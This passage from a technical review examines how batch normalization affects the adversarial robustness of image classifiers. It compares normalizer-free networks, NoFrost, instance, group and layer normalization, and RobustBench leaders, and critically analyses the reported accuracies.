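These figures are for an attacker who knows the network's weights and can read every other image in the batch. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such access would be difficult to get in practice, and they leave attacks with less knowledge to future work. The results show that the weakness exists, but real attackers would probably be less successful.

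Wu and colleagues tested three defences. The first was to start from an adversarially trained network. With eight malicious images, this cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80 percentage points, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

The second defence blends running and batch statistics, as Schneider and colleagues do for small batches. An attacker can't change the running statistics, so giving them more weight reduces the effect of the malicious images. With a weight of 0.6 on the running statistics and an adversarially trained network, attacks using 20 malicious images succeeded only about 20% of the time, and accuracy on corrupted images did not fall. In a batch of 200, a weight of 0.6 corresponds to $N=300$ in the blending formula. Schneider and colleagues suggest values of $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images, but they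 chose those values for accuracy, without considering an attacker.

The third defence keeps running statistics in the last few BN layers, because the attack shifts the statistics most in the later layers. Doing this for eight layers, in addition to the blend, lowered the attack's success rate against a standard network by about 40 points. Even with 16 layers, it reduced accuracy on corrupted images by only about 2 points, which fits Benz and colleagues' finding that re-estimation helps mostly in the early layers. None of the defences is complete, and Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker with more malicious images may still succeed.

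*MedBN* (2024) addresses the same weakness: the network adapts to the test images before classifying them, and some of those images may be malicious. Part of the problem is that one extreme value can move a mean any distance. In a channel with activations of 1, 3, 3 and 9, raising the 9 to 109 moves the mean from 4 to 29, while the median stays at 3. The median is safe only while malicious values are a minority, and even then an attacker can move it within the range of the benign values.

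## Adversarial training of networks without normalization layers

A network without normalization layers has no batch statistics for clean and adversarial images to share, and no running statistics that could be inaccurate, but it is hard to train. Without BN, Galloway and colleagues couldn't train a VGG network deeper than 13 layers on CIFAR-10. The Fixup initialization they used for a WideResNet makes deeper networks trainable, but these networks are usually less accurate on ImageNet than well-tuned ones with BN. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind closed most of that gap with normalizer-free residual networks, and a year later Wang and colleagues adversarially trained such networks.

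### Controlling the residual branches

A residual network is a chain of blocks. Each block passes its input through a few layers, called the residual branch, and adds the result to the input, which a skip connection carries past those layers. If the branch preserves the variance of its input and its output is uncorrelated with that input, the variance doubles at every block. ResNet50 has 16 blocks, so the variance would grow by a factor of 65,536. Batch normalization prevents this by rescaling the activations inside each branch.

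Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, replaced this rescaling with two constants per block:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+\alpha\,f_\ell\!\left(\frac{x_\ell}{\beta_\ell}\right).$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the input to block $\ell$, $f_\ell$ is its residual branch, and $\beta_\ell$ is the standard deviation the input should have before training starts. Dividing by $\beta_\ell$ gives the branch an input with variance 1. The constant $\alpha$ is small, 0.2 in their experiments, so each block adds $\alpha^2 = 0.04$ to the variance. Starting from 1, the variance reaches 1.4 after ten blocks, and the eleventh block divides its input by √1.4, or about 1.18. Wherever the network reduces the image's resolution, the skip connection also uses the divided input, which resets the variance to 1.04.

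The researchers calculate $\beta_\ell$ in advance rather than measuring it on data, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images. They also multiply each branch by a learned number that starts at zero, so most blocks just copy their input at the start of training.

### Scaled weight standardization

The constants work only if each branch preserves variance, and with ordinary random weights it doesn't. The cause is ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. If its inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its outputs have a mean of about 0.40. A unit in the next layer that sums $N$ of these outputs, with weights averaging $m$, has a mean of $0.40\,Nm$.

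Random weights drawn from a distribution centered on zero almost never average exactly zero. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and with standard initialization their average typically differs from zero by about 0.0025. This gives the output a mean of about 0.56 above or below zero, compared with a standard deviation of 0.83. The offset is the same for every image, so it makes the network's representations of different images more alike, and it builds up with depth.

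Brock and colleagues remove the offset by standardizing the weights of every filter:

$$\hat W_{ij}=\gamma\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt N},$$

in which $N$ is the number of weights feeding unit $i$, known as the fan-in, $\mu_i$ is their average and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. In this formula $\gamma$ is a fixed constant for the activation function, unlike BN's learned scale.

Suppose a filter has the weights 1, 3, 3 and 9. Their mean is 4, their standard deviation is 3 and $\sqrt N$ is 2, so with $\gamma = 1$ they become −0.5, −0.17, −0.17 and 0.83. The new weights sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every input doesn't change the output. Their squares sum to 1, so if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the output has the same variance as each input. ReLU lowers the variance of a standard Gaussian input to about 0.34, and setting $\gamma$ to 1/√0.34,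 or about 1.71, restores it to 1.

Wang and colleagues give the same formula but describe $N$ as the batch size, which is almost certainly a slip. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, a second DeepMind paper (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021), states that $N$ is the fan-in. If $N$ were the batch size, going from a batch of 256 to one of 1,024 would halve every weight. With a batch of 256, the formula would divide the 576-weight filter by 16 instead of 24, and each such layer would multiply the variance by 2.25.

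Unlike BN, weight standardization does not amplify faint patterns, because its formula fixes the length of a filter regardless of how much the training data vary along it. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, BN enlarged the output of the filter that computes their difference, so an attack that moved each pixel by 0.05 shifted that output by 0.5. Before the factor $\gamma$, the filter's standardized weights are 0.71 and −0.71, and the same attack shifts the output by only 0.07.

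The network can still learn to amplify the pattern, because Brock and colleagues also give each filter an unbounded learned gain and bias, which serve the same function as BN's scale and shift. A normalizer-free network therefore drops BN's statistics but keeps a version of the parameters that had to be separate for mixed training to work in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments.

### Regularization and gradient clipping

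Without BN's random noise, the normalizer-free ResNets fitted the training images better but were less accurate on test images. Brock and colleagues compensated with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole blocks. With both, a 288-layer network reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as its BN counterpart. The design also works with small batches, and after a short training run with four images per batch, a ResNet-50 had 69.9% accuracy without normalization and 55.7% with BN.

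Strong data augmentation and batches of 4,096 images or more still caused trouble. BN helps with large batches because it allows higher learning rates. The second DeepMind paper deals with both problems by adaptive gradient clipping, which limits how far one update can move the weights of a unit relative to their current size. If $W_i$ are the weights of unit $i$ and $G_i$ is their gradient, the rule is

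$$G_i\;\to\;\lambda\,\frac{\|W_i\|}{\|G_i\|}\,G_i\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad\frac{\|G_i\|}{\|W_i\|}>\lambda .$$

$\lambda$ is a chosen threshold, unrelated to the mixing weight in adversarial training. If the weights have length 2, the gradient has length 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the ratio is 0.05, which exceeds $\lambda$, so the rule shortens the gradient to length 0.02. At a learning rate of 1.6, a plain gradient step changes the weights by 1.6% of their length instead of 8%. A minimum of 0.001 for $\|W_i\|$ keeps weights that start at zero from getting stuck there.

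Brock and colleagues clipped the gradients of every layer except the last. Clipping mattered most for large batches, where training needed a lower threshold to stay stable. With clipping and a redesigned architecture, normalizer-free networks reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. These results are all clean accuracies, so they show that BN is dispensable for ordinary image classification but don't show how removing it affects robustness.

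### NoFrost on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues' method, NoFrost (normalizer-free robust training), trains a normalizer-free ResNet on an even mixture of clean and adversarial images, with all parameters shared between the two. Following Xie and Yuille, they reason that if BN fails because one mean and variance can't describe both groups, a network without those statistics should not fail on the mixture.

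They trained ResNet26 and ResNet50 on ImageNet at an epsilon of 8. They also used a fast version of AutoAttack that keeps its two PGD variants but omits FAB and Square Attack. The full version would give equal or lower robust accuracy.

Their main tables don't include a BN network trained only on adversarial images. As a rough substitute, the table below adds ResNet50 results at a test epsilon of 8 from *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a collection of code and pretrained networks. The two groups may have set up their attacks differently, so small differences between their results in the PGD column mean little.

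| ResNet50 | Training images | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack, fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoFrost | mixed, epsilon 8 | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |
| BN, Wang and colleagues | mixed, epsilon 8 | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
| BN, Engstrom and colleagues | adversarial only, epsilon 8 | 47.91 | 19.6 | – |
| BN, Engstrom and colleagues | adversarial only, epsilon 4 | 62.42 | 13.1 | – |
| BN, Engstrom and colleagues | clean only | 76.13 | 0.01 | – |

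NoFrost beats the BN network with mixed training on all three measures. Its clean accuracy is 15 points higher and only about 2 points below that of standard training. (The paper's abstract gives NoFrost's accuracy under PGD as 23.56%, about a point higher than the table does.)

NoFrost's lead under AutoAttack is 3.1 points, much smaller than its lead on clean images. About half of it comes from higher clean accuracy, since an image that the network already gets wrong can't count towards robust accuracy. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, 12.6% were still classified correctly under AutoAttack with NoFrost and 10.5% with BN. At BN's rate of 10.5%, NoFrost's robust accuracy would have been 7.8%, which would still give it about half of its lead. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for ResNet26 but not for ResNet50, so it is unclear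 how much of the other half is due to chance.

### Comparison with dual BN

Dual BN is the closest competitor to NoFrost because both address the same problem. Wang and colleagues took a weighted average of the output scores from Dual BN's two branches, and the choice of weight trades clean accuracy against robustness.

They report a better balance for NoFrost, which needs no weight and passes each image through the network only once. They report that its clean accuracy is 0.42 points higher than dual BN's, but the paper's introduction gives this figure for ResNet50 and its results section gives it for ResNet26.

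The comparison is better evidence that NoFrost is a practical method than that BN's statistics are the problem. Dual BN already gives each group its own statistics, so if mixed statistics were BN's only problem, dual BN should do about as well as a network without BN. An advantage for NoFrost over dual BN would have to come from something else, such as the awkwardness of combining two branches or other features of the normalizer-free design.

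### Margins, boundary thickness and smoothness

Wang and colleagues also looked for properties of the trained networks that could explain the results. One was the margin, the distance from an image to the boundary between classes. A related measure, boundary thickness, uses a straight line from an image of one class to a point that the network assigns to another. It is the length of the part of this line where the difference between the two classes' probabilities lies between two chosen levels.

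Suppose the line has length 4, and the difference drops to 0.75 a quarter of the way along and to 0 at the halfway point. The thickness between those two levels is a quarter of the line's length, or 1. A network whose prediction flips abruptly has a thin boundary. The third property was smoothness, meaning how little the network's output changes when the input changes slightly.

They found that NoFrost had larger margins and was smoother than the BN networks, and they argue that this makes it less sensitive to perturbations. Benz and colleagues similarly found that their networks had steadier gradients without BN after standard training.

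However, a measure based on probabilities also depends on how confident the network is. Dividing all the output scores by 2 leaves every decision and the true distance to the boundary unchanged, but the probabilities change more gradually, so the boundary appears thicker. Mixed training could also have produced smoother networks for reasons unrelated to normalization. The measurements describe how the trained networks differ but can't show that removing BN caused the difference.

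### Is the robustness real?

NoFrost's accuracy falls from 22.45% under PGD to 9.36% under the fast AutoAttack, a stronger attack that causes it to misclassify more than half of the images it got right under PGD. The BN network with mixed training lost a similar share, from 13.57% to 6.23%, so this weakness isn't specific to NoFrost. The PGD accuracies greatly overstate both networks' robustness.

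Clean accuracy is another reason for caution. NoFrost's was 69.87% when trained at an epsilon of 2, 66.05% at 4 and 74.06% at 8. Stronger adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy further, so the rise at 8 is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with shared BN showed the same kind of rise, and at the larger epsilon it had almost no robustness under AutoAttack. NoFrost's robustness didn't fall that far, but it too may partly have learned to defeat the training attack. An unreported difference in training settings between the three NoFrost networks could also explain the rise.

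The Square Attack results also suggest that NoFrost's advantage under PGD may come partly from gradients that mislead PGD. Square Attack uses no gradients, and some of the BN baselines did better than NoFrost against it. If NoFrost's advantage came entirely from being harder to fool, it should hold whether or not the attacker uses gradients.

The BN network that NoFrost beat also had unusually low clean accuracy, 17 points below that of standard training. In earlier ImageNet experiments, mixed training with shared BN lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points for the ResNet-152 of Xie and Yuille at an epsilon of 16, and by 3.2 points for the ResNet-50 of Xie and colleagues at an epsilon of 4. Those networks kept most of their clean accuracy, and Xie and Yuille's lost its robustness under strong attack. Here NoFrost comes closer to that pattern than the BN network does. Differences in the training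 attack could explain this, but it remains unclear how much of the 15-point lead comes from NoFrost and how much from a weak baseline.

Xie and Yuille had also found that mixed training with ordinary BN withstood strong attacks at an epsilon of 8, but Wang and colleagues got 6.23% at the same epsilon. The results may conflict because Xie and Yuille used targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand. Network size could also matter. Xie and Yuille found that even a ResNet-152 was shallow for adversarial training and that adding layers made it more robust, so ResNet26 and ResNet50 may be too small to reach high robust accuracy on ImageNet with any kind of normalization.

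### The missing comparisons

Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images alone, a baseline that the mixed-training comparison lacked. Their network trained at an epsilon of 8 kept 19.6% accuracy under PGD, 6 points more than the BN network with mixed training. Their network trained at an epsilon of 4 about matched that mixed network under PGD and had 3 points more clean accuracy. These results suggest that mixed training of the BN network did no better than training on adversarial images alone with a weaker attack.

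NoFrost has 26 points more clean accuracy than the purely adversarially trained network, but these figures don't establish which is more robust. NoFrost is slightly more robust under PGD, but PGD overstated its robustness by a factor of more than two. If the purely adversarial network lost only a few points under AutoAttack, it would be far more robust than NoFrost. Engstrom and colleagues report no AutoAttack result because their library came out before AutoAttack.

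Comparing a normalizer-free network with a BN network, both trained only on adversarial images, would help test whether BN's problem is the mixture of clean and adversarial images. If the normalizer-free network did better even without that mixture, its advantage would have to come from removing BN's other effects or from the new architecture. If it did better only with mixed training, that would be good evidence that BN handles mixtures badly.

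Even a full set of such comparisons would not isolate the effect of BN, because the two kinds of network differ in more than the missing layer. The normalizer-free ResNet also has standardized weights, rescaled branches and a different gain on each activation function, and any of these could affect robustness. One could separate these effects by putting BN layers back into a normalizer-free network, or by standardizing the weights of an ordinary BN network. Adding BN layers is feasible, since Brock and colleagues put a single one after the first convolution of a normalizer-free network and found that it made training stable under strong augmentation. Even one added layer would be worth testing under attack, because Galloway and colleagues had found that a single BN layer was enough to make a small network fragile.

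### Later work

It is unclear whether anyone has independently repeated the ImageNet experiment. Rebuffi and colleagues write that removing BN in this way keeps clean accuracy high but reduces robustness to stronger attacks. They give no figures, and refer to a discussion on NoFrost's code page. Their statement seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' table, where NoFrost does better than BN under AutoAttack as well. The two would be consistent if Rebuffi and colleagues meant BN networks trained only on adversarial images.

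Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments make the theory behind NoFrost less plausible. At an epsilon of 4, their fully shared networks with LN and GN lost almost all their robustness, even though they had no batch statistics to mix. NoFrost also shares every parameter, so removing the statistics shouldn't be enough to prevent the same loss. NoFrost did somewhat better, with 9.36% under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8, but Rebuffi and colleagues trained against only two steps of PGD, and a weak training attack makes collapse more likely. Training NoFrost with separate gains and biases for clean and adversarial images would show whether it has the same problem.

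### Bounded functions in place of normalization

Newer work on removing normalization mostly concerns transformers, which normally use LN. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that LN in a trained transformer often maps its inputs to its outputs along an S-shaped curve. They replaced the layer with a function of that shape, Dynamic Tanh, which acts on each activation separately:

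$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\tanh(\alpha x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number. Transformers with Dynamic Tanh matched or beat those with normalization on tasks that included image recognition, image generation and language modelling, mostly without retuning. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) compares many such functions and recommends Derf, which uses the error function, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)$, where $s$ is a learned shift. It reports better results for Derf than for LN and Dynamic Tanh across vision, speech and DNA modelling, and attributes most of the gain to better performance on new data, since Derf did not fit the training data more closely.

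These functions could plausibly improve or harm robustness. The slope of Dynamic Tanh never exceeds $\alpha$ in magnitude, whatever the data. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a shift of 0.05 in an activation shrinks to 0.025 near 0 and to 0.00025 near 6. An attack therefore can't exploit a direction merely because the training data barely vary along it, as it can with BN. However, large weights in the layers before and after the function can undo this limit, and the flat ends of the curve weaken the gradient, which can stall PGD.

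There seem to be no published adversarial tests of networks that use Dynamic Tanh or Derf, whether trained normally or adversarially. A useful test would compare transformers with LN and with Dynamic Tanh at similar clean accuracy, and would include both PGD and Square Attack.

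## Adversarial training with layer, group or instance normalization

Replacing BN with LN, GN or IN changes a network far less than making it normalizer-free, because the rest of the network can stay the same. In Xie and Yuille's mixed training, a GN network was far more robust than one with shared BN. BN has done better in later comparisons.

### Instance normalization on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tried IN as a simpler alternative to NoFrost. They trained ResNet26 on an even mixture of clean and adversarial ImageNet images at an epsilon of 8, with 10 steps of PGD in training and 20 in testing. The last column of the table is accuracy under PGD divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack.

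| ResNet26 | Clean | PGD | Share that stays correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | 52.65 | 10.55 | 20.0 |
| IN | 56.78 | 11.06 | 19.5 |
| NoFrost | 70.13 | 12.24 | 17.5 |

Instance normalization gives higher accuracy than batch normalization, by 4.1 points on clean images and 0.5 points under attack. The gain under attack comes entirely from the higher clean accuracy, since the share of correctly classified clean images that stay correct under attack is slightly lower with instance normalization.

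Wang and colleagues report the variation between runs only for NoFrost, whose accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three seeds. If the other two networks vary as little, a difference of half a point is more than chance. It might still disappear under a stronger attack, because the comparison with IN uses only PGD. The fast version of AutoAttack lowered the BN network's accuracy from 10.55% to 3.78% and NoFrost's from 12.24% to 5.04%.

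The clean accuracies are more informative. After standard training, IN normally does worse than BN, and its error was 4.8 points higher in Wu and He's ResNet-50. Here IN has the higher clean accuracy, so mixed adversarial training seems to hurt BN more than IN. This follows from Xie and Yuille's explanation, because IN never combines the statistics of different images.

However, IN recovers only 4.1 of the 17.5 points of clean accuracy that separate BN from NoFrost. Adding the 4.8 points usually lost with IN gives about 9, or half the gap. This estimate is rough because the 4.8-point loss was measured on a deeper network, but it suggests that much of NoFrost's advantage does not come from avoiding shared batch statistics.

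### Batch, group and instance normalization on small images

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, compared BN, GN and IN in adversarially trained residual networks. Each network used one type of normalization throughout, and they repeated the experiment three times for each type. The attacks included 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, and the paper's usual epsilon for these on CIFAR-10 is 8. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with BN, then with IN.

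| Data | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.11 / 85.34 | 55.36 / 54.49 | 51.43 / 49.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.77 / 56.56 | 29.91 / 28.41 | 25.35 / 22.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.09 / 17.25 | 20.68 / 10.69 | 16.25 / 8.18 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, IN matches or slightly exceeds BN on clean images, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.1 and 2.7 points lower, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the loss. IN was also the least robust layer in most of Benz and colleagues' tests after standard training, so adversarial training does not remove its disadvantage.

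On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, the IN network has low robust accuracy because it failed to learn the task. Replacing BN with IN halves accuracy under AutoAttack, but it cuts clean accuracy by even more, from 42% to 17%. Of the images that each network classifies correctly, 47% stay correct under AutoAttack with IN and 39% with BN.

One possible reason is that IN discards the overall strength of each channel's response. Suppose a channel has the activations 1, 1, 1 and 5 at four positions in one image, and 10, 10, 10 and 50 in another. IN turns both into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so the next layer receives the same values even though the channel responded ten times as strongly to the second image. BN uses the same mean and standard deviation for both images, which preserves the difference. But IN discards the same information on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy did not suffer, so this loss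 alone can't explain the failure on Tiny-ImageNet.

GN came much closer to BN. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 55.8%, about half a point higher than BN's. Averaged over the paper's measures, BN ranked 1.5 and IN 2.7, which leaves about 1.8 for GN, since the three average ranks must add up to 6. Huang and colleagues conclude that BN is the best of the three, particularly on Tiny-ImageNet.

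GN's small lead under PGD may not reflect greater robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gap between BN and IN was 0.9 points under PGD and 2.1 under AutoAttack, so the error in a PGD comparison of two normalization layers can be larger than GN's lead.

### Why the swaps disagree

Instance normalization was more robust to PGD attacks than batch normalization (BN) in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but less robust in Huang and colleagues'. The experiments used different images and networks, but the training loss may explain more of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained on a plain sum of the clean and adversarial losses, a setting where BN layers shared between clean and adversarial examples do especially badly.

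Zhang and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 16 support this explanation. When clean and adversarial images shared everything, BN was the least robust of the four normalization layers under AutoAttack. When each group of images had its own scale and shift, BN was the most robust, though the BN network also kept separate statistics for each group. BN therefore appears to be a poor choice for plain mixed training but a good one when the method keeps the two groups from interfering with each other.

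All these swaps were tested under training settings that researchers have mostly developed on networks with BN. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, changing only the weight decay raised a WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 6 points, nearly three times the gap between BN and IN on CIFAR-10. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each type of normalization layer.

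Results on small images may also not carry over to ImageNet. Huang and colleagues found that a standard squeeze-and-excitation block, which rescales each channel according to the content of the image, slightly lowered robustness on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that such a block raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet by 2.1 points. They traced the conflict to a setting that controls the block's size. The ranking of BN, GN and IN could depend on similar details, such as the number of groups in GN.

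### Normalization in the leading robust models

Another way to judge BN is to look at which layers the most robust networks use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) maintains a public ranking of robust classifiers. It evaluates every network with AutoAttack at a fixed epsilon and accepts results from other attacks that bring the accuracy lower. The table shows selected networks from the rankings published with the RobustBench software, with an epsilon of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The newest entries in those rankings date from 2024, so later networks may have overtaken the leaders.

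| Data | Place | Network | Usual layer | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | BN | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | BN | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | BN | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| ImageNet | 1 | Swin-L | LN | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| ImageNet | 5 | ConvNeXt-L | LN | 78.02 | 58.48 |
| ImageNet | 7 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | LN | 77.00 | 57.70 |
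| ImageNet | 16 | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | LN | 72.72 | 49.46 |
| ImageNet | 17 | Redesigned WideResNet-101-2 | BN | 73.44 | 48.94 |

RobustBench lists architectures but not normalization layers, so the fourth column gives the layer in each architecture's standard design. The use of BN is best documented for the two redesigned WideResNets, because Peng and colleagues state that their blocks use BN unless otherwise specified. The two WideResNets above them on CIFAR-10 come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which chose the architecture because it is widely used for this problem.

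On ImageNet, networks from families that normally use LN hold all of the top 16 places. One such family is ConvNeXt, a modernized ResNet with LN in place of BN. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained the versions with a convolutional stem, a few small convolutions that process the image before the main network, and used LN there too. Their largest ConvNeXt led at the time but has since fallen to seventh place, behind two Swin-L networks, another ConvNeXt-L and three entries that modify or combine such networks. Swin, a transformer, also uses LN, so LN still leads.

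### Why rankings can't isolate the layer

The CIFAR-10 ranking favors BN, while the ImageNet ranking favors LN. Neither ranking shows that robust networks need a particular type of normalization, because the networks also differ in many other ways that have large effects. The table below compares switching from IN to BN with several changes that keep the type of normalization fixed.

| Change | Network and data | Attack | Before | After |
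|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN to BN | residual network, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 49.3 | 51.4 |
| ReLU to SiLU | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD | 30.6 | 34.1 |
| Four changes of design | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD | 30.6 | 39.7 |
| Pre-training, augmentation, longer training | ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | AutoAttack | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| Generated images, newer training method | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 50.2 | 70.7 |

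SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, replacing ReLU with SiLU added 3.5 points, more than BN gained over IN on either CIFAR dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues use SiLU in all their networks, so it probably accounts for part of their lead over older networks with ReLU.

Peng and colleagues redistributed the network's depth and width, altered its first layers, added squeeze-and-excitation blocks and used SiLU. They trained each version three times, with standard deviations of 0.3 points or less, so the total gain of 9.1 points is far too large to be chance. The redesigned ResNet-50 has 27 blocks instead of 16, and therefore more BN layers, but redistributing the depth and width alone raised accuracy under PGD by 3.3 points. If adding BN layers does any harm, the benefits of the new depth and width outweighed it.

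Singh and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T by changing its training in three steps. Starting from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images added 4.5 points, heavy augmentation added another 4.9, and extending adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs added 2.1. The second step depended on the first, since training with heavy augmentation failed without the pre-trained starting point.

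Data made the largest difference. Peng and colleagues list results for an unmodified WideResNet-70-16 trained with three methods. Accuracy under AutoAttack varied by about 20 points, although the network and its BN layers stayed the same. Ordinary adversarial training gave 50.2%, a newer method that adds a million images from a generative model gave 65.0%, and a version with 50 million gave 70.7%.

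The order on ImageNet can even reverse when the networks compared have more similar training. Peng and colleagues' redesigned ResNet-50 with BN has 26 million parameters, and the ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem has 28.6 million.

| Network | Starting point | Clean | AutoAttack, epsilon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with stem, LN | random | 64.2 | 37.6 |
| Redesigned ResNet-50, BN | random | 70.2 | 44.1 |
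| ConvNeXt-T with stem, LN | pre-trained, heavy augmentation, 300 epochs | 72.7 | 49.5 |

When both networks start from random weights, the one with BN is 6.5 points more robust. With Singh and colleagues' full training method, the one with LN is 5.4 points more robust. These results are poor evidence for either layer because which network is more robust depends on the training method. Neither figure isolates the effect of normalization, since the architectures also differ and the two groups used different training settings.

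The choice of networks adds another bias. The CIFAR-10 ranking includes no ConvNeXt or Swin networks. Singh and colleagues remark that several modern architectures that do well on ImageNet hardly work on CIFAR-10, so researchers have little reason to enter them. In the ImageNet ranking, the most robust BN network has 104 million parameters and started from random weights. No BN network there had the pre-training that Singh and colleagues gave their ConvNeXts.

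A direct test would be to replace LN with BN in ConvNeXt-T and repeat Singh and colleagues' full procedure, including the pre-training on clean images, because weights trained with LN won't suit BN.

### What the CIFAR-10 leaders imply for the case against BN

The CIFAR-10 results rule out the strongest version of the case against BN, that it prevents strong robustness. Networks with BN in nearly every block reach 71% to 74% accuracy under AutoAttack and take the top places in the ranking. Purely adversarial training of similar networks gave about 50%, and the improvement since then did not require removing BN.

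Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network with TRADES, so it also learned from clean images. Including clean images in the loss therefore doesn't stop a BN network from becoming robust. Zhang and colleagues likewise succeeded in adding a TRADES-like penalty to a network with shared BN. However, TRADES code can put clean and adversarial images in separate batches.

BN might still lower scores by a few points, a loss that better data and more computing power have more than made up for. If so, an equally large network with GN or LN might score higher. A large loss is unlikely for ordinary residual networks on small images, because when Huang and colleagues replaced BN, GN did about as well and IN did worse. They did not test networks as large as today's best, or train for as long.

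Bartoldson and colleagues' work also gives a reason not to blame BN for the whole gap between 73.7% robust accuracy and 100%. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. From these answers, the researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. If we assume that people would correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set is about 90%.

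The researchers also trained WideResNets of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from these factors. The formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the human figure. A lower ceiling would have suggested that something in the architecture, possibly BN, holds these networks back. But the prediction is a very long extrapolation, since reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and training their best network took a little over $10^{21}$.
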